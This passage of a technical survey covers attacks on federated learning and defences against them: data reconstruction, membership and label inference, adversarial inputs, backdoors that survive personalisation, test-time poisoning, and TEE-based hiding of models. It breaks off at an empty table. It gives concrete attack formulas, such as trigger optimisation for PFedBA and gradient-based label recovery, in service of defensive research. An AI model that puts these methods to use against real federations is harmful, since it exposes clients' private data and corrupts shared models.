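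These tests consider only rounds in which a single image of the targeted class appears, which may be rare. In the TinyImageNet test with 40 clients, the 32 honest ones used 32 images each. If the clients drew these images evenly from the 200 classes, a round would contain about five images of any given class, and exactly one in only about 3% of rounds. In the CIFAR-100 test with 40 honest clients, exactly one would appear in about one of every 30,000 rounds. When two or four targeted images appeared together, the features of similar images blended and the scores fell to between 0.09 and 0.15. PGLC is therefore a more plausible threat to rare classes, such as an unusual diagnosis, than to common ones.

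The attack can also noticeably reduce the global model's test accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 fell from 69.8% to 62.0% when the attacker had data on only some classes, and to 64.9% when it had no data on the targeted class. Larger batches and more clients made the reconstructions worse, although Wei and colleagues argue that an attacker could compensate by poisoning the model more strongly.

### Testing for a known record

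Membership inference is a more limited goal than reconstruction, because the attacker already has the record, such as a patient's discharge data, and only tries to learn whether another client trained on it. In FedPoisonMIA, the attack that Mo and colleagues propose, the attacker gives its candidate records wrong labels and trains on them. If an honest client has the same record with the right label, that client's training pulls the model back toward the correct answer. The attacker then runs the model on each candidate and treats the records that the model still classifies correctly as members.

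An update from mislabelled records alone would look unusual, so the attacker mixes in a gradient from correctly labelled ones:

$$g = \alpha\, g_{\mathrm{attack}} + g_{\mathrm{mask}}$$

The attacker selects the masking records one by one and then sets $\alpha$. It tries to make the angle between its update and the honest ones as large as possible, but no larger than the widest angle between two honest updates. A server that removes outliers may then discard an honest update and keep the false one.

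In most published tests, the attacker measures these angles using the honest clients' updates. An attacker with those updates could invert them directly, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary client could infer. Mo and colleagues also ran a test on Texas hospital discharge records in which the attacker saw only the updates of its own ten clients, out of 50. The next table gives the percentage of candidates that each attack classified correctly when all clients had similar data.

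| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Server adds noise | Angular trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive (checks whether the model is right) | 58.7 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 57.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 77.3 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 72.0 |
| AGREvader (an earlier attack that masks its updates) | 76.7 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 73.0 | 71.7 |
| FedPoisonMIA | 84.3 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 75.7 |

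Every accuracy figure comes from the attack's best round, which a real attacker couldn't identify without already knowing which candidates were members. With 300 candidates, half of them members, random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about three points. The best of several hundred independent rounds of guessing would score about 59%. Training rounds are not independent, so choosing the best one probably inflates the score by less than this, but the passive attack may still have revealed almost nothing about membership. The active attacks scored too high for choosing the best round to explain their results.

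FedPoisonMIA's score under plain averaging rose from 84.3% to 89.7% when the attacker had access to the honest updates. The comparison is only approximate, because the attacker with access controlled one client of ten, while the attacker without it controlled ten of 50. In other tests with a single malicious client, the attack's accuracy fell as the total number of clients rose from 8 to 30.

Mo and colleagues' own defence is the angular trimmed mean in the last column. The server calculates the average angle between each update and all the others, discards the updates with the largest averages and combines the rest. This lowered FedPoisonMIA's accuracy by almost nine points but left it well above chance. The defence also can't run under secure aggregation.

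In a test of the defence, an attacker who knew about it and adjusted its update to get past the filter scored 72.1%, less than the 75.7% of ordinary FedPoisonMIA. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a stronger adaptive attack than the one tested must exist. The test doesn't show how well the defence would hold against it.

Adding noise at the server did not reduce FedPoisonMIA's accuracy. Mo and colleagues call this defence differential privacy, but they report neither an $\varepsilon$ nor a limit on the size of updates. Without such a limit, noise provides no proven privacy guarantee. The result is a warning against relying on an arbitrary amount of noise, but it isn't evidence of how well the attack would work against user-level differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$.

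### An attacker with a client's view and the server's control

*Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, by Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, studies a malicious server that uses secure aggregation. Much like a client, the server sees only the combined result of each round, but it can also change the global model before sending it out. The experiments show how much an attacker who controls the model can extract from an aggregate.

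The attacker knows most of a person's record and wants to infer one missing attribute. It picks a neuron in the global model and retrains the neuron's incoming weights on its own similar data. The neuron then gives a positive response to the target's record if the attribute is present, a slightly negative response if it is absent, and a strongly negative response to other records. Gomes and colleagues use an activation function whose slope is positive for the first response, negative for the second and almost zero for the third. The slope multiplies the gradient passing through the neuron, so the sign of the neuron's gradient in the aggregate reveals whether the attribute is present. Other clients' data barely affect that gradient, so averaging doesn't hide it.

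On celebrity photographs, the attack scored about 80% or more for every attribute tested. The score is the area under the ROC curve, limited to false-positive rates of at most 25%, and guessing would give 50%. On records of phone users' permission choices, the attack scored only from about 50% to just over 70%.

Gomes and colleagues have clients check the weights they receive for signs of an attack. Before training, each client compares the distribution of every relevant neuron's weights with the distribution in the previous global model. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the client restores the neuron's old weights and continues training. This defense detected nearly all the attacks with almost no false alarms, and left the attacker no better off than guessing. Watching for a sudden drop in the model's performance on a client's own data also detected most attacks, but it raised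 more false alarms when clients had different kinds of data, and a client that detected an attack had to leave the federation.

The main detection results used a threshold chosen with knowledge of the attacks, although a fixed threshold worked about as well on the phone data. Gomes and colleagues did not test the check against malicious clients. PGLC might be harder to detect, because it can shift the whole model gradually over several rounds instead of rewriting one neuron at once.

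### What the client has to receive

All these experiments use images or tables of records, so they don't measure how much text a client could extract from a federated language model. However, Yue and colleagues note that reconstruction attacks in general can recover text as well as images. The table compares what the client-side attacks need.

| Attack | Past global models | Aggregation rule | Number of honest clients | Other requirements | If the client never receives the aggregate |
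|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maliciously curious client (Yue and colleagues) | Two in a row | Unknown; the attacker tries several | Needed, with the batch size | An autoencoder for similar images | Fails |
| PGLC (Wei and colleagues) | Two in a row for each attempt, late in training | Not needed | Not needed | Usually several malicious clients | Fails |
| Gradient ascent (as tested by Mo and colleagues) | The current one | Not needed | Not needed | Candidate records | Fails in its original form |
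| FedPoisonMIA (Mo and colleagues) | The current one | Not needed | Not needed | Labelled candidate records; a sample of normal updates | Fails in its original form; a simpler version may work if the client can see predictions |

Both reconstruction attacks invert the change between two successive versions of the global model, so they fail if the attacker does not receive the aggregate. The attacker could still send false updates, but it would have nothing to reconstruct images from. Access to only the finished model after training would not be enough either.

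Hiding the model does less to prevent membership inference. FedPoisonMIA infers membership from predicted labels, so a client could still use it if its device ran the hidden model and displayed the predictions. The client could mislabel its candidate records, mix in ordinary records to mask them, and let the protected training program compute the update. It could not choose the masking records by their gradients, but that may not matter much. When Mo and colleagues chose them at random, the attack's accuracy under the plain average fell from 88.4% to 77.1%. They did not test an attacker without access to the model's parameters.

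Hiding the global model from clients also prevents honest clients from checking what the server has sent, because the weight check that Gomes and colleagues propose works only if each client can read two successive global models.

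## Experiments in which clients hold different models or only part of one

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker held a full copy of the model it was trying to damage or study. But in personalised federated learning, an attacker has to use its own model as a stand-in for the victim's, and in vertical and split learning, it holds only part of the model. Experiments on these systems give a better idea of how much less effective an attack is when the target differs from the model the attacker holds.

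### Altered inputs that carry over from one model to another

In the evasion attacks that Kim and colleagues studied in 2023, clients made small changes to inputs to fool each other's models. The attackers used projected gradient descent, which starts from an input $x_0$ with the correct label $y$ and repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + a\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L(w; x_k, y)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the attacker's own model, which stays fixed. The gradient measures how each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, affects the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's signs and moves every value by $a$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the result is too far from the original input, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Kim and colleagues used ten steps with $a = 0.01$ and a maximum distance of 4.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values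 of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is a change of about 0.08 in each.

The altered input often fools a similar model too. A small change $\delta$ raises the victim's loss by approximately $g_v\cdot\delta$, where $g_v$ is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input. If the attacker makes a change of length $B$ along its own model's gradient, the victim's loss rises by about

$$B\,\lVert g_v\rVert\cos\theta$$

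where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the models are identical, the cosine is 1 and the attack has its full effect. If the cosine is 0.3, it has 30% of that effect. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so an attack computed on an unrelated model would do almost nothing. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on some of the same features, which keeps their gradients partly aligned. Taking only the signs of the gradient changes the exact formula but not the principle.

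Kim and colleagues divided each dataset unevenly among 40 clients and had every client attack every other. They compared federated averaging, the personalised method FedEM and local training, in which each client trains alone. They also tested an attacker who had not taken part in the training. They used CIFAR-10, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Fake News (articles to classify as real or fake). The last two columns give the share of altered inputs that the victims still classified correctly.

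| Data | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack by a fellow client | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated averaging | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Local training | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CelebA | Federated averaging | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| CelebA | Local training | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
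| Fake News | Federated averaging | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Fake News | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Fake News | Local training | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Under federated averaging, a fellow client has the same model as its victims, and its altered inputs fooled them every time. On CIFAR-10, the outsider did almost as well with a different model. It was less successful on CelebA and Fake News, although the victims' accuracy on Fake News was still only 0.25, which is worse than guessing between real and fake.

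This outsider had an unusually good stand-in, because Kim and colleagues trained it by federated averaging as well, with a different random seed. A real outsider would have to collect comparable data and guess the architecture. The outsider's results therefore show how much protection comes from keeping the exact parameters secret when the attacker has nearly everything else, and on CIFAR-10 it was very little. So hardware that hides the parameters from a client may not stop an attacker who can train a good enough stand-in elsewhere.

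The drop in accuracy for personalised and local models partly reflects how Kim and colleagues measured it. They measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's own data but robustness on altered versions of the attacker's data. When clients hold different mixtures of classes, a model fitted to one client's data will misclassify some of another client's images, even unaltered ones. The fall from 0.76 to 0.13 for FedEM on CIFAR-10 therefore overstates the effect of the attack.

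On the other hand, FedEM hides less from a fellow client than the word "personalised" suggests. In these tests, each client's model was a weighted mixture of three models:

$$h_n = \pi_{n,1}h_1 + \pi_{n,2}h_2 + \pi_{n,3}h_3$$

The server averages the clients' versions of each of the three component models and sends the averages to every client. Only the weights $\pi_{n,1}$, $\pi_{n,2}$ and $\pi_{n,3}$ are specific to client $n$. Since the weights add up to one, the attacker lacks only two numbers about the victim's model, apart from any difference in the latest local training. Kim and colleagues' basic attacker used its own mixture. When several attackers with different mixtures averaged the changes they had computed for the same input, they fooled FedEM models more often.

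### Training against altered inputs

A common defence against altered inputs is to include them in training, with their correct labels. This is adversarial training, and its aim is to find parameters that work well even for the worst permitted change:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Kim and colleagues had each client replace half of its training data with inputs altered to fool its current model. They combined this with federated averaging and with FedEM, and called the FedEM version of the defence pFedDef. If some clients' devices are too slow to produce many altered inputs, pFedDef has better-equipped clients with similar data produce more.

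| Data | Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack by a fellow client | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated averaging with adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Federated averaging with adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Federated averaging with adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
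| Fake News | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Kim and colleagues claim a relative improvement of at least 60% against fellow clients. The 60% figure corresponds to the increase from 0.30 to 0.48 on CIFAR-10, and the gains on the other two datasets were larger. But pFedDef's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14 percentage points lower than that of adversarially trained federated averaging, and pFedDef did worse against the outsider on all three datasets. An operator who worries mainly about outsiders would do better with the simpler defence.

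Adversarial training made the shared model much harder to fool with attacks built on a substitute model, but it did much less against an attacker who held the shared model itself. Giving clients different models restored some of the protection. Kim and colleagues measured the average distance between two clients' decision boundaries, for ordinary inputs and in the directions an attack would use. It rose only from 6.8 under FedEM to 8.8 under pFedDef for ordinary inputs, but from 4.5 to 32.7 in the attack directions. The clients' models therefore stayed fairly similar on ordinary data but no longer shared the same weaknesses. Attackers who combined their perturbations gained little against pFedDef.

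Clients could also personalise their models more simply, by training the adversarially trained global model further on their own data. This made the models about as robust as pFedDef to attacks by fellow clients, but too much extra training reduced ordinary accuracy because the models began to overfit.

### Backdoors in personalised models

A backdoor planted in personalised models has to survive a stage of training that the attacker can't influence. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested how well backdoors do so under six personalised methods. In four of the methods, clients share the full model. In the other two, each client keeps some layers to itself. Under FedRep, it keeps the final layer, which turns the features that earlier layers extract into a class label. Under FedBN, it keeps the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values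 passing through the network.

One client out of 100 (200 for handwriting) was malicious and took part in every tenth round. It could change only its training data, so it added a trigger to half its images and gave them a false label. One attack, called BadNet, used a 3 × 3 pattern in the corner as the trigger. Another, called Blended, mixed a faint cartoon image into the whole picture.

On CIFAR-10 with the larger of two networks, the BadNet attack succeeded on 89% of images with the trigger under ordinary federated averaging, and the Blended attack on 98%. Among methods that share only part of the model, FedRep kept Blended below 20% and the other three attacks below 10% on the same network, and FedBN kept all four below 20%. When clients shared the full model, even 50 passes of further training on a client's own clean data did not change the success rate on the smaller network.

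Qin and colleagues then examined the features that FedRep's shared layers extracted. Images with the trigger formed their own cluster, so these layers had learned to recognise the trigger. That part of the backdoor remained, but the victims' final layers had been trained only on clean data and had never learned to connect the cluster with the false label.

Protection also depended on differences between the clients' data. When all clients drew their data from the same distribution, their private batch-normalisation layers became more alike, and FedBN no longer stopped Blended on the larger network.

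Qin and colleagues proposed Simple-Tuning, which is based on FedRep. Each client resets the final layer of the finished model to random values and retrains that layer on its own data. This reduced the success rate of the Blended attack from 77% to 14% on the smaller network and from 98% to 47% on the larger one. Retraining the final layer without resetting it had almost no effect.

### Triggers designed to survive personalisation

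Attackers can also choose a trigger that depends less on the victims' final layers. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes BapFL, in which malicious clients try to plant the backdoor in the shared feature layers. These clients control their entire local training process, while the attackers in Qin and colleagues' tests could change only their data.

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, go further with an attack called PFedBA. The attacker optimises the trigger so that learning the backdoor looks almost the same to the model as learning the ordinary task. Let $x\oplus\tau$ be an image with trigger $\tau$ pasted into it and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker searches for

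$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \sum_{(x,y)} \big\lVert \nabla_w L(w;\,x\oplus\tau,\,y^*) - \nabla_w L(w;\,x,\,y)\big\rVert_2$$

One step of a victim's clean training shows why this helps. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the backdoor's loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by about $-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$. Clean training therefore leaves the backdoor's loss roughly unchanged if the two gradients are perpendicular, and strengthens the backdoor if they point in similar directions.

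The attacker calculates these gradients on the latest shared model. Under FedRep or FedBN, it adds its own private layers to the shared ones, so its complete model again stands in for the victims' models. It needs no information about the victims' private layers beyond their architecture. In the first round of the attack, before any poisoning, it also searches for a trigger that makes the current model give the false label. Some of PFedBA's success may therefore come from the trigger acting as an adversarial example rather than from poisoning the model. The trigger is also fairly large, covering an 8 × 8 square in the middle of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image.

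Lyu and colleagues tested attacks on ten personalised federated learning methods, with ten malicious clients out of 100. Against FedRep, one of these methods, their PFedBA attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of inputs with the trigger across four datasets, while accuracy on inputs without it hardly changed. Older attacks succeeded on only 10% to 38% of inputs with the trigger on Fashion-MNIST, but some also succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

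| CIFAR-10 experiment | Malicious clients | Attack | Success under FedBN | Success under FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, larger network | 1 of 100, every tenth round | BadNet and two others | Below 20% | Below 10% |
| Qin and colleagues, larger network | 1 of 100, every tenth round | Blended | Below 20% | Below 20% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10 of 100 | Ordinary poisoned training | 44% | 60% |
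| Lyu and colleagues | 10 of 100 | PFedBA | 99% | 99% |

Lyu and colleagues' tests had many more attackers. Ten clients took part in each round of both experiments, but Qin and colleagues' attacker supplied one of every 100 updates, while Lyu and colleagues' attackers supplied an average of one in ten. This may explain why ordinary poisoned training succeeded so much more often under FedRep in the later study. PFedBA clearly improved on ordinary poisoned training, but the two studies don't show how well PFedBA would work with a single malicious client that takes part only occasionally.

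The FedBN results in Lyu and colleagues' paper also look odd. They match those for federated averaging with fine-tuning to the last printed decimal in five of seven rows on CIFAR-10 and six of seven on CIFAR-100, including PFedBA and the test with no attack. This would happen if the private layers had made no difference in those runs, but private batch-normalisation layers should change at least the accuracy. FedRep therefore provides better evidence here about sharing only part of a model.

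A later test suggests that FedBN offers little protection against ten malicious clients. In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) found that even BadNet succeeded 94.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 under FedBN. Their own attack, which changes an image's frequencies, including the component that sets its average brightness, reached 96.8%. That 1.9-point gain is small given standard deviations of two to four points. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Bad-PFL* that backdoors with hand-designed triggers survive poorly in personalised models. In Birhan and colleagues' test, however, the Bad-PFL attack reached 91.6%, slightly less than BadNet, which uses a hand-designed trigger.

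The frequency-based trigger was much harder to remove when Birhan and colleagues applied I-BAU, a method for making a trained model unlearn a backdoor. On one network, I-BAU reduced BadNet's success rate from 98.1% to 9.5%, but reduced that of the adaptive version of DCInject only from 99.1% to 66.4%. On another, BadNet still succeeded 58.6% of the time and DCInject 90.3%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BDPFL*, report a much more effective defence. Each client trains one model for sharing and another for its own use, and each model learns partly by imitating the other's outputs. The imitation also covers intermediate layers, with a weight of

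$$\beta_l = \frac{1}{1+\gamma l}$$

for layer $l$. If $\gamma = 1$, the first layer has a weight of 0.5 and the fourth a weight of 0.2. Zhu and colleagues give deeper layers less weight because they expect backdoors to pass through them more easily. The two models also compare heat maps of the image regions that influence their decisions, which should discourage the private model from focusing on a trigger.

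BDPFL reduced PFedBA's success rate from 97–100% to 1–6% on three image datasets, and BapFL's from 64–96% to about 2% or less. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The defence's designers ran these tests themselves, against attacks that others had already published. PFedBA optimises a trigger against the expected personalisation process, so an attacker who knew about BDPFL could try to include its imitation step in that optimisation.

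### Poisoning a model while clients are using it

Personalisation can continue after training. Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, for instance after a camera has become blurry, and clients can share these updates through a server. One popular method, Tent, adjusts the normalisation layers to make the model more confident in its predictions. An attacker can exploit this by supplying inputs that make the model confident in wrong answers or give it low confidence in general.

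*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack in a system of ten clients, five of them malicious. The attacker receives the global model but can't see the other clients' data or updates. It forecasts their next contribution by averaging the last few changes in the global model, much as in the subtraction method described earlier, then adds its own planned update to approximate the next global model. It alters images to harm this approximate model as much as possible while keeping their feature statistics close to those of clean images.

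The table shows the accuracy of benign clients that used Tent on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images.

| Setting | CIFAR-10-C (10 classes) | CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients adapt separately, no attack | 81.1% | 68.6% |
| Federated averaging, no attack | 81.2% | 68.1% |
| Federated averaging, five malicious clients | 78.0% | 55.2% |

On CIFAR-100-C, the attack lowered benign clients' accuracy by 13 percentage points. Sharing their adjustments had given these clients no advantage even without an attack, so under attack they would have done better adapting separately. Iftee and colleagues present the attack as a threat from one or a few clients, but in their main results half the clients are malicious, and none of the guarantees for robust aggregation would apply at that proportion.

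They also compared the attack with a white-box version that had the other clients' data and the model's current gradients. The extra knowledge made almost no difference. With the main attack's objective, benign clients' accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 54.6% under the white-box attack and 55.2% under the ordinary one. With some other objectives, the ordinary attack did slightly more damage. Both attackers had a recent copy of the global model, so the comparison suggests that knowing the victims' data adds little once an attacker has that copy. It doesn't show whether the attack would work without the global model.

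### What one part of a model reveals about the labels

In vertical learning, a bank might know which customers have defaulted on a loan, and a shop might know what those customers have bought. The shop runs a bottom model, which turns each customer's purchases into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The bank runs a top model, which combines this embedding with the bank's own to make a prediction. The bank then compares the prediction with the true label and sends back a gradient, which the shop uses to improve its bottom model. A client that runs only the first layers in split learning can be in a similar position to the shop.

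The shop can read and change its entire bottom model but has no access to the top model or the labels. Its most obvious target is therefore the labels, which show who has defaulted. *Vertical Federated Learning: Concepts, Advances and Challenges* (2022) explains that which attacks the shop can use depends on the kind of gradient it receives.

The easiest case is a separate gradient for every customer. Suppose the top model only adds the parties' scores for each class and converts the totals into probabilities. With the standard loss, the gradient of the score for class $c$ is

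$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c]$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for three classes and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The only negative number identifies the label. This is direct label inference, and *LEA* (2026) lists no additional data among its requirements. A top model with trainable layers of its own mixes these numbers together, so their signs no longer reveal the label directly.

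Averaging the gradient over several customers doesn't always hide the labels either. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack on logistic regression, a simple model with two classes. For a batch of $s$ customers, the shop obtains

$$g = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is what it knows about customer $i$. It knows every $x_i$, so the only unknowns are the $s$ coefficients $p_i-y_i$. If it has at least as many features as there are customers in the batch, and the customers' features are linearly independent, it can solve for all of them. A model that starts with small weights predicts about 0.5 for everyone, which makes the coefficient about −0.5 for a customer who defaulted and +0.5 for one who didn't.

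For example, suppose the shop has two features for each of two customers, with values (1, 0) and (1, 1), and obtains the gradient (0, 0.25). The second feature is nonzero only for the second customer, so that customer's coefficient must be 0.5. For the first component of the gradient to be 0, the first customer's coefficient must then be −0.5, so the shop learns that the first customer defaulted.

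For neural networks, the shop can use gradient inversion to recover labels. It adjusts guessed labels, instead of dummy images, until they reproduce the gradient of its bottom model. *Vertical Federated Learning: A Structured Literature Review* (2022) reports that Zou and colleagues reconstructed labels accurately this way even when the parties encrypted their messages homomorphically. The encryption protects the messages in transit, but the shop still ends up with a readable gradient for its own model.

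Decision trees leak labels in a different way. While building a tree, the bank tells the other parties which customers have reached each branch, so that those parties can propose how to split each group further. The attacker can link customers who end up in the same branch. Because the tree groups people with similar labels, customers with many links between them probably share a label.

### Building the missing part of the model

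In passive model completion, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, an attacker that can't learn anything useful from the gradients builds a substitute for the top model. The attacker trains its bottom model exactly as the protocol requires, then adds its own classification layer and trains the combination on a few examples whose labels it already knows. The finished model predicts the labels of all the others.

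The shop can also interfere with training to get a more informative bottom model. *KDk* (2024) describes an active version of the attack in which the attacker increases its learning rate. Its bottom model then improves faster than the other parties', and the top model comes to rely on it more. To keep the larger steps from overshooting, the attacker adjusts them separately for each parameter.

*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) questions how much a bottom model learns about labels. It measured the statistical dependence between the labels and each layer's outputs, and found it much weaker in the bottom model than in the top one. The bottom models mostly extract features, while the top model learns to connect those features with labels. This division becomes more pronounced as more parties take part and each holds fewer features. The paper proposes a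 defence that further weakens the connection between bottom models and labels.

A shop with some labelled customers could train an ordinary classifier on their purchases without taking part in federated learning. If purchases predict defaults well, that classifier will also infer many labels correctly. Only model completion's improvement over such a classifier reflects information leaked by the federated system. The success rate of a label inference attack alone can therefore exaggerate the danger of vertical learning.

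Inferred labels can also help an attacker plant a backdoor. The shop can't change the bank's labels, but if it knows which training customers have the label it wants, it can add a fixed pattern to their embeddings. The top model may learn to associate the pattern with that label. Later, the shop adds the pattern to any customer's embedding to get the same prediction. VILLAIN, an attack published in 2023, combines label inference and backdoors in much this way. The shop has one advantage over a phone in federated averaging, because the bank needs the shop's embedding for every new prediction and the shop can apply the trigger itself. The weight that the top model gives to the shop's embedding limits the shop's influence, which is another reason for an attacker to make its bottom model learn faster.

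### Sharing only predictions

In federated distillation, clients exchange predictions instead of parameters. They run their models on a common set of unlabelled examples and send the predictions to a server, which averages them. Each client then trains its own model to match the average. A client therefore learns about the others only through their combined predictions, although it could use these to train a substitute model and search for altered inputs that also fool the other clients' models. The server can also limit poisoning more easily. If ten clients have equal weight and must send valid probabilities, one of them can change the average probability of a class by at most 0.1. This bound disappears if clients send unnormalised scores and the server doesn't limit their size. An honest-but-curious client can still remove its own predictions from the average to obtain the average prediction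 of the other nine for every common example. If some of those examples are also in another client's private data, unusually confident predictions may reveal this.

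## Prototypes that hide the global model from clients

A system that hides the global model has to let clients train parameters that they can't read. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) outlines two ways to do this: training inside a TEE on the client's device, or training on encrypted parameters that only the server can decrypt.

### Training inside a TEE

Besides keeping its contents secret from the device's owner, a TEE (also called an enclave) stops the owner from changing how a program inside it runs, except through the program's inputs. It also provides attestation, which is proof to a remote party of which program is running. A round of training would then go as follows:

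1. The TEE sends the server a signed hash of the program it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, so the server can check that this is the expected training program.
2. The server encrypts $w^t$ so that only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it, and sends it to the client.
3. The device passes the encrypted model and the client's own data into the TEE. The program decrypts the model, trains it and computes the update.
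4. The program encrypts the update with a key known only to itself and the server. The device forwards the result, which its owner can't read.

Kairouz and colleagues expected several obstacles. Many phones had no suitable TEE, and existing TEEs had little memory and no access to GPUs, which do most of the computation in training large networks. It was also hard to rule out side channels, such as running times or memory access patterns that reveal something about the hidden data.

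Memory is still a problem on small devices. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) puts the protected memory of a typical TEE at a few megabytes. PPFL, a 2021 system for Arm's TrustZone, works around this by training one layer at a time. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) reports that this tripled the running time and affected how well the model learned.

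Protection now slows training much less on servers of the kind a hospital or bank might own. Casella trained two image classifiers with three clients and an aggregating server, all on machines with Intel TDX, a newer TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. With encrypted connections, training took 13% to 47% longer than without protection. In an earlier study on older machines, Intel SGX, which protects a single application, added 60% to 110% to the training time.

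TDX, the faster option, has a drawback if the aim is to hide the model from the client. Casella notes that it requires trusting the guest operating system, all its applications and the virtual machine's administrators. This suits a hospital that rents a cloud server and doesn't trust the cloud provider. But if the hospital administers the virtual machine itself, it can read the model. To prevent this, the federation's operator would have to supply a virtual machine that the hospital can run but not log in to.

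NVIDIA Confidential Computing, described in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), extends TEE protection from the CPU to the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts its overhead at under 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for running a trained model, though, and training moves more data between machines. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still describes most widely available TEEs as limited to the CPU, and full training inside one as often impractical. The 2019 design is therefore becoming realistic for organisations with recent servers, but not yet for a large population of phones.

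### SecFL, a full version

*SECFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) runs both the clients' local training and the server's aggregation inside SGX enclaves. The clients first agree on a policy that specifies the permitted code and input files. A separate program, the Security Policy Manager, enforces the policy. The manager runs in its own enclave so that clients can check it before relying on it.

The training code and data are encrypted on disk. When a client wants to join, the manager checks that the client's enclave is genuine and has loaded the agreed code and files. If both checks pass, the manager sends the decryption keys directly into the enclave. Models and updates travel over encrypted connections between enclaves, so even an administrator of the client's machine can't read them. A counter service prevents anyone from substituting an outdated model or dataset.

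Attestation can detect a client that changes the training program, or one that changes its data after the policy is fixed. Quoc and Fetzer claim that it can detect all malicious clients, but it would miss a hospital that put false diagnoses in its files from the start, because a hash shows only that a file is unchanged. *Modular Federated Learning* makes the same point about client TEEs in general.

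The short paper describes a demonstration and gives no measurements of running time or accuracy. Casella's SGX figures give a rough idea of the overhead, because they come from a similar setup that uses the same federated learning software and runs both sides inside enclaves.

### Pelta, a partial version

*Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) proposes hiding only the part of a model that an attacker needs to craft deceptive inputs. A longer paper, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023), tests the idea on more models and attacks. Both papers assume an honest-but-curious client that uses its copy of the model to find, for example, stickers that make other clients' cars misread a road sign.

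Pelta keeps the model's first layers in the TEE and leaves the rest readable because protected memory is limited. Queyrut and colleagues put TrustZone's protected memory at up to 30 MB in some settings, while a modern transformer often takes up more than 500 MB.

This works because the attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. By the chain rule, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\delta$$

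where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the output of the first layers, and $J$ contains the derivatives of that output with respect to each pixel. The attacker can calculate $\delta$ from the readable layers, but $J$ stays in the TEE. Suppose an image has two pixels, $\delta = (0.5, -0.2)$ and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient is then (−0.1, −1.2), so the attacker should darken both pixels, the second much more. An attacker that knows only $\delta$ can't tell which pixel to change or in which direction. Hiding a middle layer instead wouldn't be enough, because the device would still hold correct gradients for the layers before it. Pelta also has to hide the first layers' weights, since the derivatives of a linear layer are its weights.

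Queyrut and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that each model had classified correctly. The attacker knew everything except the shielded values and replaced the missing derivatives with a randomly initialised operation that stretched $\delta$ to the size of the image. The table gives the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly, first without the shield and then with it.

| Attack | Vision transformer ViT-L/16, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network BiT-M-R101x3, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer ViT-L/16, ImageNet |
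|---|---|---|---|---|
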